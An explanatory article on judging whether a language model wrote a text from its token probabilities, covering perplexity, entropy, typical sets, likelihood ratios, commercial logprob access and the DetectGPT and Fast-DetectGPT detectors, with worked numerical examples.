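# A language model's own token probabilities as evidence that it wrote a text

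## What does it mean for a model to find a text probable?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. The same calculation can be run on text that somebody else wrote, such as a newspaper article or a student's essay, and it gives a probability for each word. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) points out that text generated by a model tends to look predictable under that model's own probabilities, and that many detectors of machine-written text rely on this.

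Token probabilities are less direct evidence of authorship than they seem, because a model that would readily have produced a text may not have produced it. Understanding this distinction requires some idea of what the probabilities are.

### Writing and scoring

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Falcon-7B, a small model that anyone may download, has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. It splits the sentence "Hello, my dog is cute" into six tokens, including one for the comma.

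At each step, the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a distribution. A separate, much simpler procedure called sampling then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a sentence that begins "The sun". The word "also" is an unlikely next token, but sampling will sometimes pick it. Once it has, the distribution shifts towards "rises", because *The Sun Also Rises* is a well-known book title. So an improbable token can make the ones after it quite probable.

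The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on through all n tokens. If there was a prompt, every term is also conditional on it.

To score an existing text, we run the model over it without drawing any tokens at random, and at each position we look up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The model doesn't need to have written the text. The source model is the one that wrote the text, or that someone suspects wrote it, and the scoring model is the one whose probabilities we use to examine it. They may be the same model. Mudireddy and colleagues observe that scoring gives only the distributions that follow the tokens actually in the text, not what the model would have predicted if an earlier token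 had been different.

### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Each halving of the probability adds 1, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The log-perplexity of a text is the average surprisal of its tokens, and its perplexity undoes the logarithm:

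log-perplexity = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

perplexity = 2^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model is given the question "What is that noise in the kitchen?" and scores the answer "The kettle is boiling." The probabilities below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 1 |
| kettle | 1/16 | 4 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

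The surprisals add up to 10 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 1,024 for the whole answer. Their mean is 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable for the model. Almost any long text has a tiny total probability, so without dividing by the number of tokens, a dull report would look less probable than a strange sentence just because it is longer.

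Some papers use natural logarithms instead. The unit is then the nat (about 1.44 bits), and perplexity is e raised to the average. The answer about the kettle has a log-perplexity of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, and its perplexity is 4 with either logarithm.

Real values are much more uneven than these. The tutorial *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* (2024) prints the 25 surprisals that one version of Falcon-7B assigns to the opening of a machine-written passage. They range from 0.03 nats (a probability of about 97%) to 11.5 nats (about 1 in 100,000) and average just under 4 nats, a perplexity of roughly 52. Six of the 25 tokens account for about three fifths of the total. One of the six is high only because the tutorial cuts the passage off after 100 characters, in the middle of "groundbreaking". The leftover fragment has a surprisal of 8.9 nats, while the token at that position in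 the full passage has 0.5. The perplexity of a sentence or two can thus depend heavily on a few tokens, and even on where the text ends.

Surprisal belongs to the token that came. Entropy belongs to the distribution before any token has come, and is the surprisal to expect on average if the next token is drawn from that distribution:

entropy = −[p(a) log₂ p(a) + p(b) log₂ p(b) + …]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The kettle is" the model assigns 1/2 to "on", 1/4 to "boiling", 1/8 to "hot", 1/8 to "empty" and nothing to anything else. The four surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and weighting each by its probability gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. "Boiling", at 2 bits, is slightly more surprising than this average, and "on", at 1 bit, is less surprising. Entropy is zero when only one token is possible and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which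 for a vocabulary the size of Falcon's would be about 16 bits. Comparing a text's actual surprisal with its expected surprisal under the model is more informative than perplexity alone.

### What the numbers depend on

Even under one fixed model, a text's probability depends on what came before it. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) shows a Google model's predictions as a user types "The best thing about living in Toronto is the". After the first word the suggestions are generic, but by the end of the phrase they include words like "diversity" and "food".

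The same thing happens in the kettle example. Without the question about the noise, the model might assign only 1/8 to "The" and 1/4096 to "kettle", since a text could begin with almost anything. If the probabilities of the other three tokens stay the same, the surprisals are 3, 12, 2, 2 and 1 bits. The mean doubles to 4 bits and the perplexity rises from 4 to 16, even though the tokens and the model are the same. Someone examining a suspicious essay rarely has the prompt, so some detectors use a second set of probabilities to compensate.

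Temperature is a setting that changes the odds at the moment of sampling. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1 again:

new p(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / [p(a)^(1/T) + p(b)^(1/T) + …]

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the four candidates after "The kettle is" go from 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5% to about 73, 18, 4.5 and 4.5%. At T = 2 they flatten to about 37, 26, 18 and 18%. As T approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time. A scorer normally uses the unaltered probabilities and has no information about the writer's temperature, which affects how well detection works.

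A text's probability also depends on which model is used, even when the models are closely related. Developers first train a base model only to predict text from a very large collection. They then usually train it further on instructions, conversations and ratings of answers to produce an instruct model, which behaves as an assistant. Falcon-7B exists in both forms. According to the tutorial, the two have identical vocabularies, yet they produce different predictions on the same passage. The statement "the model finds this text probable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, its version and the preceding context.

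### Who can see the probabilities

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can feed such a model any text and list the complete probability distribution at every token. Radvand and colleagues name Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma as examples of open-weight models.

Companies that sell access to their models over the internet have offered less, and recently even less. They usually provide the "logprob", the natural logarithm of a token's probability, which is the surprisal in nats with the sign reversed. When Google introduced this feature for Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, Dong explained that customers could get the logprob of each token the model chose for its output, along with those of up to 20 leading alternatives. These values show how strongly the model favored the tokens it chose, but they don't give the probability of every token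 in an essay the customer supplies.

Google has dropped even this from its newer models. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer writing as J_Kvt reported that neither model returned logprobs, and the reply was that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. At OpenAI, support depends on the model. The company's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for logprobs unless they have set "reasoning effort", the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack the "none" setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that those three can still return logprobs. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support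 removed?*, users reported getting logprobs for output tokens from several models of the previous generation, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, though requests for more than one alternative often ended in a server error.

Anthropic does not provide token probabilities. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers whose software was built for OpenAI's interface, the Claude interface ignores requests for logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities) and always leaves that field in the response empty. The interface also rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models.

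Radvand and colleagues estimate a model's hidden distribution by giving it the preceding tokens, sampling the next one many times and counting the results. In most of their settings, 1,000 samples per token were nearly as good as the exact probabilities. But the method is slow, since a 300-token paragraph needs 300,000 samples at that rate, and a token with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 will most likely never appear among its 1,000. People who want to examine a text that may have come from one of the leading commercial models therefore usually score it with a different, open model, and so use one model's probabilities to judge whether another wrote the text.

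### How to tell whether a detector is any good

A detector reduces these numbers to a single score for each text and flags every text above some threshold. (For perplexity the direction is reversed, because low values are suspicious.) The detector's true positive rate is the share of texts from the suspected source that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of all other texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detector's accuracy depends on the threshold its user chooses.

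Many papers report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUROC can make a bad detector look good because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A detector might rank 95% of human texts below every machine text and the other 5%, perhaps those by the most formulaic writers, above every machine text. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but any threshold that caught even one machine text would also flag that 5% of human texts. At a university with 10,000 human-written essays and 100 machine-written ones, that would mean flagging 500 innocent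 students. A second detector might rank 90% of machine texts above every human text and the other 10% below them all. Its AUROC would be only 0.90, but it would be better for disciplinary purposes because it could catch 90 of the 100 machine-written essays without flagging any innocent students.

For this reason, *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* describes a low false positive rate as a more appropriate aim in high-stakes uses than a high area under the curve. Radvand and colleagues cite one such use, a university misconduct case involving a 100% score from Turnitin, a commercial detector. A New York court annulled the misconduct finding because the university had failed to consider contrary evidence or give the student a proper hearing.

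A false positive rate, even an excellent one, describes how a detector performs over many texts. Someone judging a single essay has narrower evidence, a list of surprisals computed by a particular model, usually without the prompt. "The kettle is boiling" would have low perplexity under almost any competent model, and people say it every day. What can a reader infer from these numbers about who wrote the text?

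## Why does a model's own text look different under its own probabilities?

When a model samples a long text from its own probabilities, the average surprisal of the tokens is close to the average entropy the model calculated at each step. In text from other sources, the two averages usually differ. The match follows from how sampling works, so it holds for bad writing as well as good. It doesn't imply that the model's own text is more predictable to it than other people's text, and sometimes it isn't.

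### Surprisal settles at the entropy

In the kettle example, the entropy after "The kettle is" was 1.75 bits, but the next token could have a surprisal of 1, 2 or 3 bits. The surprisal of a single sampled token can therefore differ from the entropy by more than a bit. Over hundreds of sampled tokens, these differences tend to cancel.

Mudireddy and colleagues turn this into a theorem, an "asymptotic equipartition property" for perplexity. For a text of n tokens, let h be the average of the entropies at its n positions:

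h = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

As n grows, the probability that the text's log-perplexity differs from h by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The value of h depends on the text. A model has almost no entropy at most positions when it recites the alphabet and much more when it writes a poem, but in both cases the log-perplexity approaches that text's h.

The textbook law of large numbers isn't enough to prove this, because it assumes independent draws and tokens depend on one another, as "rises" depends on "The sun also". The proof instead uses each token's deviation, which is its surprisal minus the entropy of the distribution that produced it. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so the expected value of the next deviation is zero whatever the earlier tokens were. The deviations are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens are not independent, and the variance of their sum is the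 sum of their variances.

Suppose also that no surprisal exceeds some ceiling L. Each deviation then has a variance of at most L², and the average of n deviations has a variance of at most L²/n. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, gives:

probability that |log-perplexity − h| > ε  ≤  L² / (nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, which completes the proof. Mudireddy and colleagues obtain the ceiling L by assuming that every token the model can produce has a probability above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰. That floor makes L about 33 bits. With a ceiling this high, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a match to within half a bit, with 95% probability, only after nearly 90,000 tokens. Real surprisals vary far less than in this worst case. If the variance is 1 per token, 80 tokens are enough.

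The paper also tests the result on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two open models, sampling each token from the 100 most likely after rescaling their probabilities. In the plotted runs, some of them 10,240 tokens long, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy, even though very long outputs could be repetitive and ungrammatical. Under Llama, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had log-perplexities several standard deviations above the entropy. Two outside texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they differ from Llama's own output in the expected way.

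The theorem applies to the distribution that the program sampled from. If a model writes at a temperature of 0.5 and someone scores the text with the unaltered probabilities, the average surprisal no longer matches the entropy. In the kettle example, the unaltered probabilities have an entropy of 1.75 bits, but under them the average surprisal is 1.36 bits for tokens sampled at temperature 0.5 and 2 bits for tokens sampled at temperature 2. A mismatch can therefore appear in text that the model did write.

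### The typical set

Mudireddy and colleagues call a text typical for a model if its log-perplexity is within a small margin of its average entropy. The typical set contains all such texts of a given length, and a long sample from the model almost certainly falls inside it. A text is "under-typical" if its log-perplexity is above its average entropy and "over-typical" if it is below.

A text can be too probable to be typical of a model. For example, a model that has two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits at every position. Its most probable string never switches tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.15 bits, but the model would produce that string only about once in 38,000 attempts at 100 tokens. Typical strings of that length switch roughly ten times. About 17 trillion strings switch exactly ten times, and although each is far less probable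 than the constant string, together they account for 13% of the model's output. A fair coin would switch about 50 times, and the strings it produces have a log-perplexity of about 1.74 bits under this model.

The typical set is also very small compared with the set of all grammatical texts. The proof assumes that the model's entropy is a fixed amount below the highest entropy that grammatical text could have. If the difference were 0.1 bits per token, fewer than one in 10³⁰ grammatical texts of 1,000 tokens would be typical. An accidental match is more likely than this fraction suggests, because people don't pick grammatical strings at random. They write about the same subjects as the model, in the language it learned from them. Mudireddy and colleagues say that their theory does not determine how much the typical sets of different models overlap, and they have not proved that a matching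 text must have come from the model.

### Same text, different models; same model, different texts

If some other source writes the text, the same argument applies with one change. The expected surprisal of the next token is now the cross-entropy, which weights each token's surprisal under the scoring model by the probability that the *source* gives it:

cross-entropy = −[q(a) log₂ p(a) + q(b) log₂ p(b) + …]

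Here q is the source's distribution and p the scoring model's. The log-perplexity of a long text approaches the average cross-entropy along it. (For a human writer, q is an idealization, since nobody can list the probabilities of a person's next word.)

By Gibbs' inequality, the cross-entropy is never smaller than the source's entropy, and the two are equal only when the distributions are identical. This follows because ln x is never greater than x − 1, so the sum of q × ln(p/q) over all tokens is at most the sum of q × (p/q − 1), which is the sum of p minus the sum of q, or 1 − 1 = 0. The cross-entropy exceeds the entropy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or simply the divergence, of the source from the scoring model.

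In a small example, three sources write with the same three tokens and draw each one independently. Model A uses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, source B with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and source C with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The table gives the log-perplexity, in bits, that a long text from each source approaches under each distribution.

| Source of the text | Scored with A | Scored with B | Scored with C |
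|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.157 | 1.446 | 1.403 |
| B | 1.899 | 1.571 | 2.654 |
| C | 0.745 | 1.363 | 0.569 |

In each row, different models score the same text. The true source always gives the lowest number, as Gibbs' inequality requires. If a reader could score a long text with every model that might have written it, the model that wrote it would give the lowest score.

Each column keeps the scoring model fixed and changes the text, and a model's own text is not guaranteed to have the lowest surprisal in its column. Under A, text from C scores 0.745 bits, well below the 1.157 bits of A's own text, because C uses A's most probable token even more often than A does. Under B, text from B scores higher than text from either of the others. Only A's own text has a surprisal that matches A's entropy of 1.157 bits, since B's text scores higher under A and C's scores lower.

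Most detectors use one scoring model to judge many texts. Mudireddy and colleagues use Gibbs' inequality to suggest flagging any text with low enough perplexity, but the inequality compares scoring models, so it can't justify a fixed cut-off between texts. The threshold they actually propose is better justified because it varies with the text. It is the average entropy plus three standard deviations, and by Chebyshev's inequality it should miss at most one in nine of the model's own texts. But it has no lower limit, so it would also accept C as the model's own.

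Some real models behave something like source B. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average surprisal was higher on their own continuations than on the human ones, and the gap widened as the text went on. On ordinary prose, larger models did little better than small ones. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the same upward drift in surprisal in GPT-2 and in an older type of neural network.

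Cao and colleagues suggest that the cause is small errors that accumulate. Sampling occasionally picks a rare token, which the model saw only a few times in training. The model then continues from an unfamiliar context, where its predictions are less certain, so further rare tokens become more likely. This is consistent with the equipartition result, since surprisal and entropy rise together.

Chatbot text often has low perplexity, in large part because of how companies tune and run their models. Few people read unmodified samples from a base model. Developers usually lower the temperature or exclude improbable tokens, which reduces surprisal. Cao and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions lowers its entropy, and that this left the largest instruct models with less entropy than their surprisal on human text.

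### How much text is enough

The surprisals of A's own tokens have a standard deviation of about 1.01 bits. If the tokens are drawn independently, the standard deviation of an average over n tokens is 1.01/√n, which is 0.32 bits for 10 tokens and 0.10 bits for 100. The expected gap between A's text and B's is 1.899 − 1.157 = 0.742 bits at any length, which is 2.3 standard deviations at 10 tokens and 7.3 at 100.

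Suppose an examiner puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. With texts of 10 tokens, about one in eight texts from A and one in six from B fall on the wrong side of it. With 100 tokens, the error rate is around one in a thousand for B and smaller for A. Texts from C take more tokens to tell apart from A's, because they average 0.41 bits below A's entropy, which is 1.3 standard deviations at 10 tokens and 4.1 at 100.

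Real text is less regular because its tokens are not independent draws from one distribution. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) looked for human edits in articles by ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model by scoring each sentence with an open model. They found log-perplexity ineffective for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer and excluded them. Longer sentences also had lower log-perplexity, because later tokens are easier to predict, so they compared each sentence only with machine-written sentences of the same length. Radvand and colleagues derive tests for texts of finite length.

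### A match does not prove authorship

An examiner who has the prompt and the model's actual sampling probabilities can compare surprisal with entropy over a long text. If the two are far apart, the model almost certainly didn't write the text. But a match isn't enough to establish that it did, and the three-token model shows why.

Suppose a source D uses the first token 64.5% of the time, the second 35.5% of the time and the third never. Under A, D's text has a log-perplexity of 1.157 bits, the same as A's own, because D's extra use of the second token offsets the missing third one. Log-perplexity can't separate the two sources, however long the text, because averaging the surprisals discards the information about which tokens produced them. Counting tokens would soon reveal the difference, since A would go 100 tokens without using its third token only about once in 38,000 texts.

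### Evidence against a stated alternative

The model in the kettle example gave "The kettle is boiling." a probability of 1 in 1,024. This is evidence that the model wrote the answer only if other possible writers were less likely to give it. If people asked about the noise give exactly this answer one time in 256, a person is four times as likely as the model to give it, and the low perplexity is misleading.

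The likelihood ratio makes the comparison explicit:

likelihood ratio = P(text if A wrote it) / P(text if B wrote it)

Bayes' rule then states how far the text should change a reader's mind:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose a text of ten tokens contains the first token seven times, the second twice and the third once. A is about 7.4 times as likely as B to produce this text. If one text in ten comes from A and the rest come from B, the odds that A wrote it are 1 to 9 before reading and 7.4 to 9 after, which is a probability of 45%. With 100 tokens in the same proportions, A is about 500 million times as likely as B to produce the text, so the initial odds hardly matter.

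If the text is instead the first token repeated ten times, its log-perplexity under A falls to 0.51 bits. This is even stronger evidence for A over B, with a likelihood ratio of about 270. But C would produce this text 12 times as often as A, so if C is a possible author, the same low perplexity counts against A. The strength of the evidence is therefore defined only relative to a specific alternative.

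In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) apply this to detection by using the ratio of a text's probability under a model to its probability under the true distribution of human writing. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more machine text at the same false positive rate than one based on this ratio. They also prove, under idealized assumptions, that the ratio is the best statistic for deciding whether a model was trained on a text, which helps explain why memorized human writing can look machine-made.

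### The limit as models improve

How fast the evidence builds up depends on how much the model differs from human writers. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person wrote the text or that a particular model did. They fix the false positive rate and ask what share of machine texts the best possible test would miss. For independent tokens, and apart from factors that change more slowly, that share falls with the number of tokens n as:

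share missed ≈ e^(−nD), where D = cross-entropy − human entropy

The error exponent D is the divergence of human text from the model, in nats per token. It equals the cross-entropy, which is the model's average surprisal on human text, minus the entropy of human language. Developers train a base model to reduce the cross-entropy, but the entropy of human language stays the same. Every improvement in prediction therefore makes D smaller and the model's text harder to detect.

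If D is 0.1 nats per token, the share missed falls to about 1% after 46 tokens. If a better model brings D down to 0.01, reaching 1% takes 460 tokens. A smaller D means each token provides less evidence, but as long as any difference remains, someone who knows both distributions can detect it in a long enough text.

Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in real text are not independent. They argue that independence makes the test easier, so their figure serves as a bound, and that similar results hold for some kinds of dependent text. They also try to bound the exponent for the best possible model that looks back over a fixed number of tokens, but that bound depends on an inequality that they conjecture but do not prove.

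Koike and colleagues give a related bound that doesn't assume independence. A test that guesses between equally likely human and machine texts can beat 50% accuracy by at most √(D/8), where D is now the divergence over the whole text. If D is 0.02 nats, accuracy can't exceed 55%. For long texts, D is usually so large that the bound doesn't rule out perfect accuracy.

These results are less discouraging for chatbots, because an assistant may be easier to detect than its base model, even if readers prefer its answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction training raises a model's surprisal on human text while lowering the model's own entropy. In Varshney and colleagues' formula, a higher cross-entropy means a larger exponent. Restricted sampling can widen the difference. If a program draws only from the 100 most likely tokens, one token from outside that list rules it out as the author,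 provided that the examiner knows the setting and the exact prompt.

### Choosing the scoring model

It seems natural to score a text with the very model under suspicion, but Kashtan and Kipnis argue that this can be the worst choice. Call the suspected model G, the human source H and the scoring model P. In the long run, the log-perplexity of each source's text under P is the source's own entropy plus its divergence from P. Changing P has no effect on the entropies, so the gap between human and machine text is widest when P makes this difference as large as possible:

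divergence of H from P − divergence of G from P

Scoring the text with G itself reduces the second term to zero, but it may also make the first term small, because developers trained G to imitate human text. Kashtan and Kipnis conclude that if G is closer to human writing than any other available model, each of those other models would give a gap at least as wide as G's. Their argument is informal, and the companion paper with the full proof was still in preparation in 2024.

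The three-token example supports part of this. Let A be the suspected model and let B stand for human writing. Their texts are 0.742 bits per token apart when scored with A and 1.251 when scored with C. But the surprisals of A's text also vary more under C, with a standard deviation of 1.91 bits per token, compared with 1.01 under A. This extra variation outweighs the wider gap. At 100 tokens, the gap is 6.5 standard deviations with C and 7.3 with A, so the suspected model is the better scorer.

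In this example, the ideal scoring distribution is proportional to A's probability for each token divided by B's, which gives 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. Ranking texts of equal length by their log-perplexity under this distribution is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. The ideal scorer is close to A but not identical to it, and finding it requires knowing B.

With real text, B is the distribution of human writing, which nobody has access to. Koike and colleagues observe that many detectors differ mainly in what they substitute for it. Binoculars uses a second language model, while DetectGPT compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself.

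## How does probability curvature detect a model's text?

Probability curvature is how much higher a text's log-probability is than that of slightly altered versions of it. DetectGPT (2023) measures it using about a hundred rewrites of the text. Later that year, Fast-DetectGPT obtained a similar measure from a single pass over the text. Both are meant to fix a problem with older detectors, which applied the same predictability threshold to every text.

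### Thresholds on probability and rank

The simplest score is the average log-probability of a text's tokens, which is the negative of its log-perplexity. The formula in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) starts at the second token because the first has no context. A detector flags any text whose average is above a fixed threshold. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of perplexity for detection back to 2008.

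Other scores use a token's rank, its place in the model's list of candidates from most to least probable. In the kettle example, after "The kettle is", "on" has rank 1 and "boiling" has rank 2. A low average rank suggests machine text. One strange word can rank in the tens of thousands and dominate the average, so many detectors average the logarithm of the rank instead. Log-rank was usually the best of these early scores, but it requires the model's full list of candidates, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

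All of these scores depend heavily on what the text is about. Suppose a person writes a standard contract clause that averages 1.5 bits of surprisal per token, and a model writes a whimsical story that averages 4 bits. Any threshold that flags the story as model-written also flags the person's clause, because contract language is more predictable. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) discusses how patent law makes human writing look like AI.

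Entropy alone is a poor way to detect a model's text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) more often found higher entropy along machine text, contrary to an early hypothesis that the model's predictions would be more confident there and so have lower entropy. It therefore treated high entropy as the sign of machine text, but the average AUROC was still only 0.57 on news and 0.38 on stories, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

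### Comparing a text with its rewrites

DetectGPT replaces the fixed standard with one made from the text itself. Mitchell and colleagues start from the hypothesis that small rewrites of a model's text usually have a lower log-probability under that model than the original, while small rewrites of a human text may have a higher or lower one. The procedure has five steps:

1. A program picks two-word spans at random and masks them until it has hidden 15% of the words.
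2. T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, writes new words into the gaps.
3. The program repeats this on the original text until it has about 100 different rewrites.
4. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
5. The program subtracts the rewrites' mean log-probability from the original's, divides by the rewrites' standard deviation, and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

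As a formula, with x for the original and m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities:

DetectGPT score = (log P(x) − m) / s

Suppose "The kettle is boiling." has a log-probability of −10 bits, and T5 rewrites it as "The pot is boiling.", "The kettle is whistling." and "The kettle was boiling.", with log-probabilities of −11, −12 and −13 bits. The rewrites have a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score is 2. If their log-probabilities were −9, −10 and −11 bits instead, the score would be zero, even though the original's probability would be the same.

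The difference handles the contract better than a fixed threshold does. If the contract is highly predictable only because of its genre, light rewrites should be highly predictable too, since they are still contracts, so the difference should be small. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation matters less, and typically raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

The rewrites have to make sense, because random words would make almost any text less probable, and the drop would be weak evidence of who wrote it. When Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random vocabulary items, detection was poor. It improved as they used larger versions of T5. Accuracy also rose with the number of rewrites and levelled off at about 100.

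### Why a model's text lies near a peak

"Curvature" is a geometric description of this comparison. Imagine log-probability as the height of a landscape in which similar texts lie close together. At the top of a hill, a step in any direction leads down. On an even slope, a step one way leads up by as much as a step the other way leads down, so the average change is zero. For a function f of one variable, the comparison is:

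f(x) − [f(x + h) + f(x − h)] / 2 ≈ −(h²/2) × f″(x)

The second derivative f″ measures how the function bends. Where the function bends downwards, f″ is negative and the left-hand side is positive. A text can vary in many directions, so Mitchell and colleagues use the trace of the Hessian matrix, which is the sum of the second derivatives along all the axes. They show that the average drop after a rewrite is approximately minus half the trace.

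The derivation assumes that the rewrites are symmetric, so that a change in one direction is as likely as the opposite change. T5 favors some words over others, and if its rewrites lean in one direction, the score reflects the slope of the log probability as well as its curvature. The derivation explains what the score approximates, but the finding that models write text where the curvature is negative came from experiments.

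The three-token sources from the previous section suggest a reason for this. Suppose source A writes and scores a text, and the gap-filler chooses tokens as source B does. Under A, A's own tokens average 1.157 bits of surprisal and B's average 1.899. Each replacement therefore lowers the log-probability by 0.742 bits on average, and replacing 15 tokens out of 100 lowers it by about 11 bits. If B had written the text, the new tokens would have the same average surprisal under A as the old ones, and the average drop would be zero.

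A different gap-filler could reverse the result. Source C's tokens average only 0.745 bits under A, so if C filled the gaps, the rewrites of A's text would be more probable under A than the original. DetectGPT works when the gap-filler's choices are less probable under the source model than the model's own, and about as probable as a human writer's.

Tokens in a text also depend on one another. If T5 changes "kettle" to "phone", then "boiling" becomes much less likely, even though T5 didn't change it. A model generates later words to fit the earlier ones, so changing the earlier ones tends to lower the probability of the rest. Human text can show a drop too, but the detector only needs the drop to be larger for machine text.

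A model almost never produces its single most probable text, as the previous section showed, so the "peak" is only local, relative to the particular rewrites that T5 makes.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a broader interpretation. Many phrasings can express the same thought, and people have no strong reason to choose one over another. A model that consistently assigns a higher probability to its own phrasing leaves a kind of accidental watermark, which would be absent if the model imitated human writing perfectly.

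### DetectGPT's results in 2023

The main experiments used five open models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion parameters: GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Each model received the first 30 tokens of a human text and continued it, and the detector had to separate the continuations from the human originals. The model that wrote the text also scored it. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

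| Human texts | Average log-probability | Log-rank | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (XSum) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

On news articles, DetectGPT was clearly better than log-rank, the strongest earlier score. It raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.95 for text from GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five models. On stories there was little room for improvement, and log-rank was slightly better for GPT-NeoX, with an AUROC of 0.95 against DetectGPT's 0.93. This was the only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset in which DetectGPT did worse than an earlier score.

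DetectGPT's AUROC fell as model size increased, which the averages don't show. On Wikipedia paragraphs, it was 0.99 for GPT-2 and 0.79 for the larger GPT-NeoX. This decline would be expected if better models choose words more as people do, but comparing five models from different developers can't isolate the effect of size.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested two models with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, whose interfaces then let customers score their own text. DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for average log-probability and 0.82 for a classifier that OpenAI had trained on many labelled GPT-2 texts. The classifier did better on news, while DetectGPT did better on answers to medical questions, a subject far from the classifier's training data.

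DetectGPT loses much of its accuracy when the model scoring a text didn't write it. Mitchell and colleagues tried every pairing of GPT-J, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, and found that detection was best when a model scored its own text. GPT-J, the largest of the three, was worse than the other two at scoring text from other models.

When Bao and colleagues later used GPT-Neo to score text from all five models, the average AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.874. That average includes GPT-Neo's own text, whose scorer did not change. For the other four models, the average fell from 0.949 to 0.847. The worst case was GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, where the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

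This is a serious limitation for anyone examining text from a commercial chatbot whose probabilities are hidden. It also fits the landscape picture, because a text that lies on a peak in GPT-2's probabilities may lie on an ordinary slope in GPT-Neo's.

### Sampling alternatives instead of rewriting

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model must process every rewrite from the beginning. A change to one word alters the context of every later word, so the program can't reuse the earlier calculation.

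Fast-DetectGPT considers alternatives to one token of the original text at a time. It draws them from the distribution that the model has already calculated at each position, using the original preceding tokens as context. If the original sentence is "The kettle is boiling.", it might draw "on", "hot" or "boiling" after "The kettle is". It then draws alternatives to the full stop with "The kettle is boiling" as context, even if it drew "hot" earlier.

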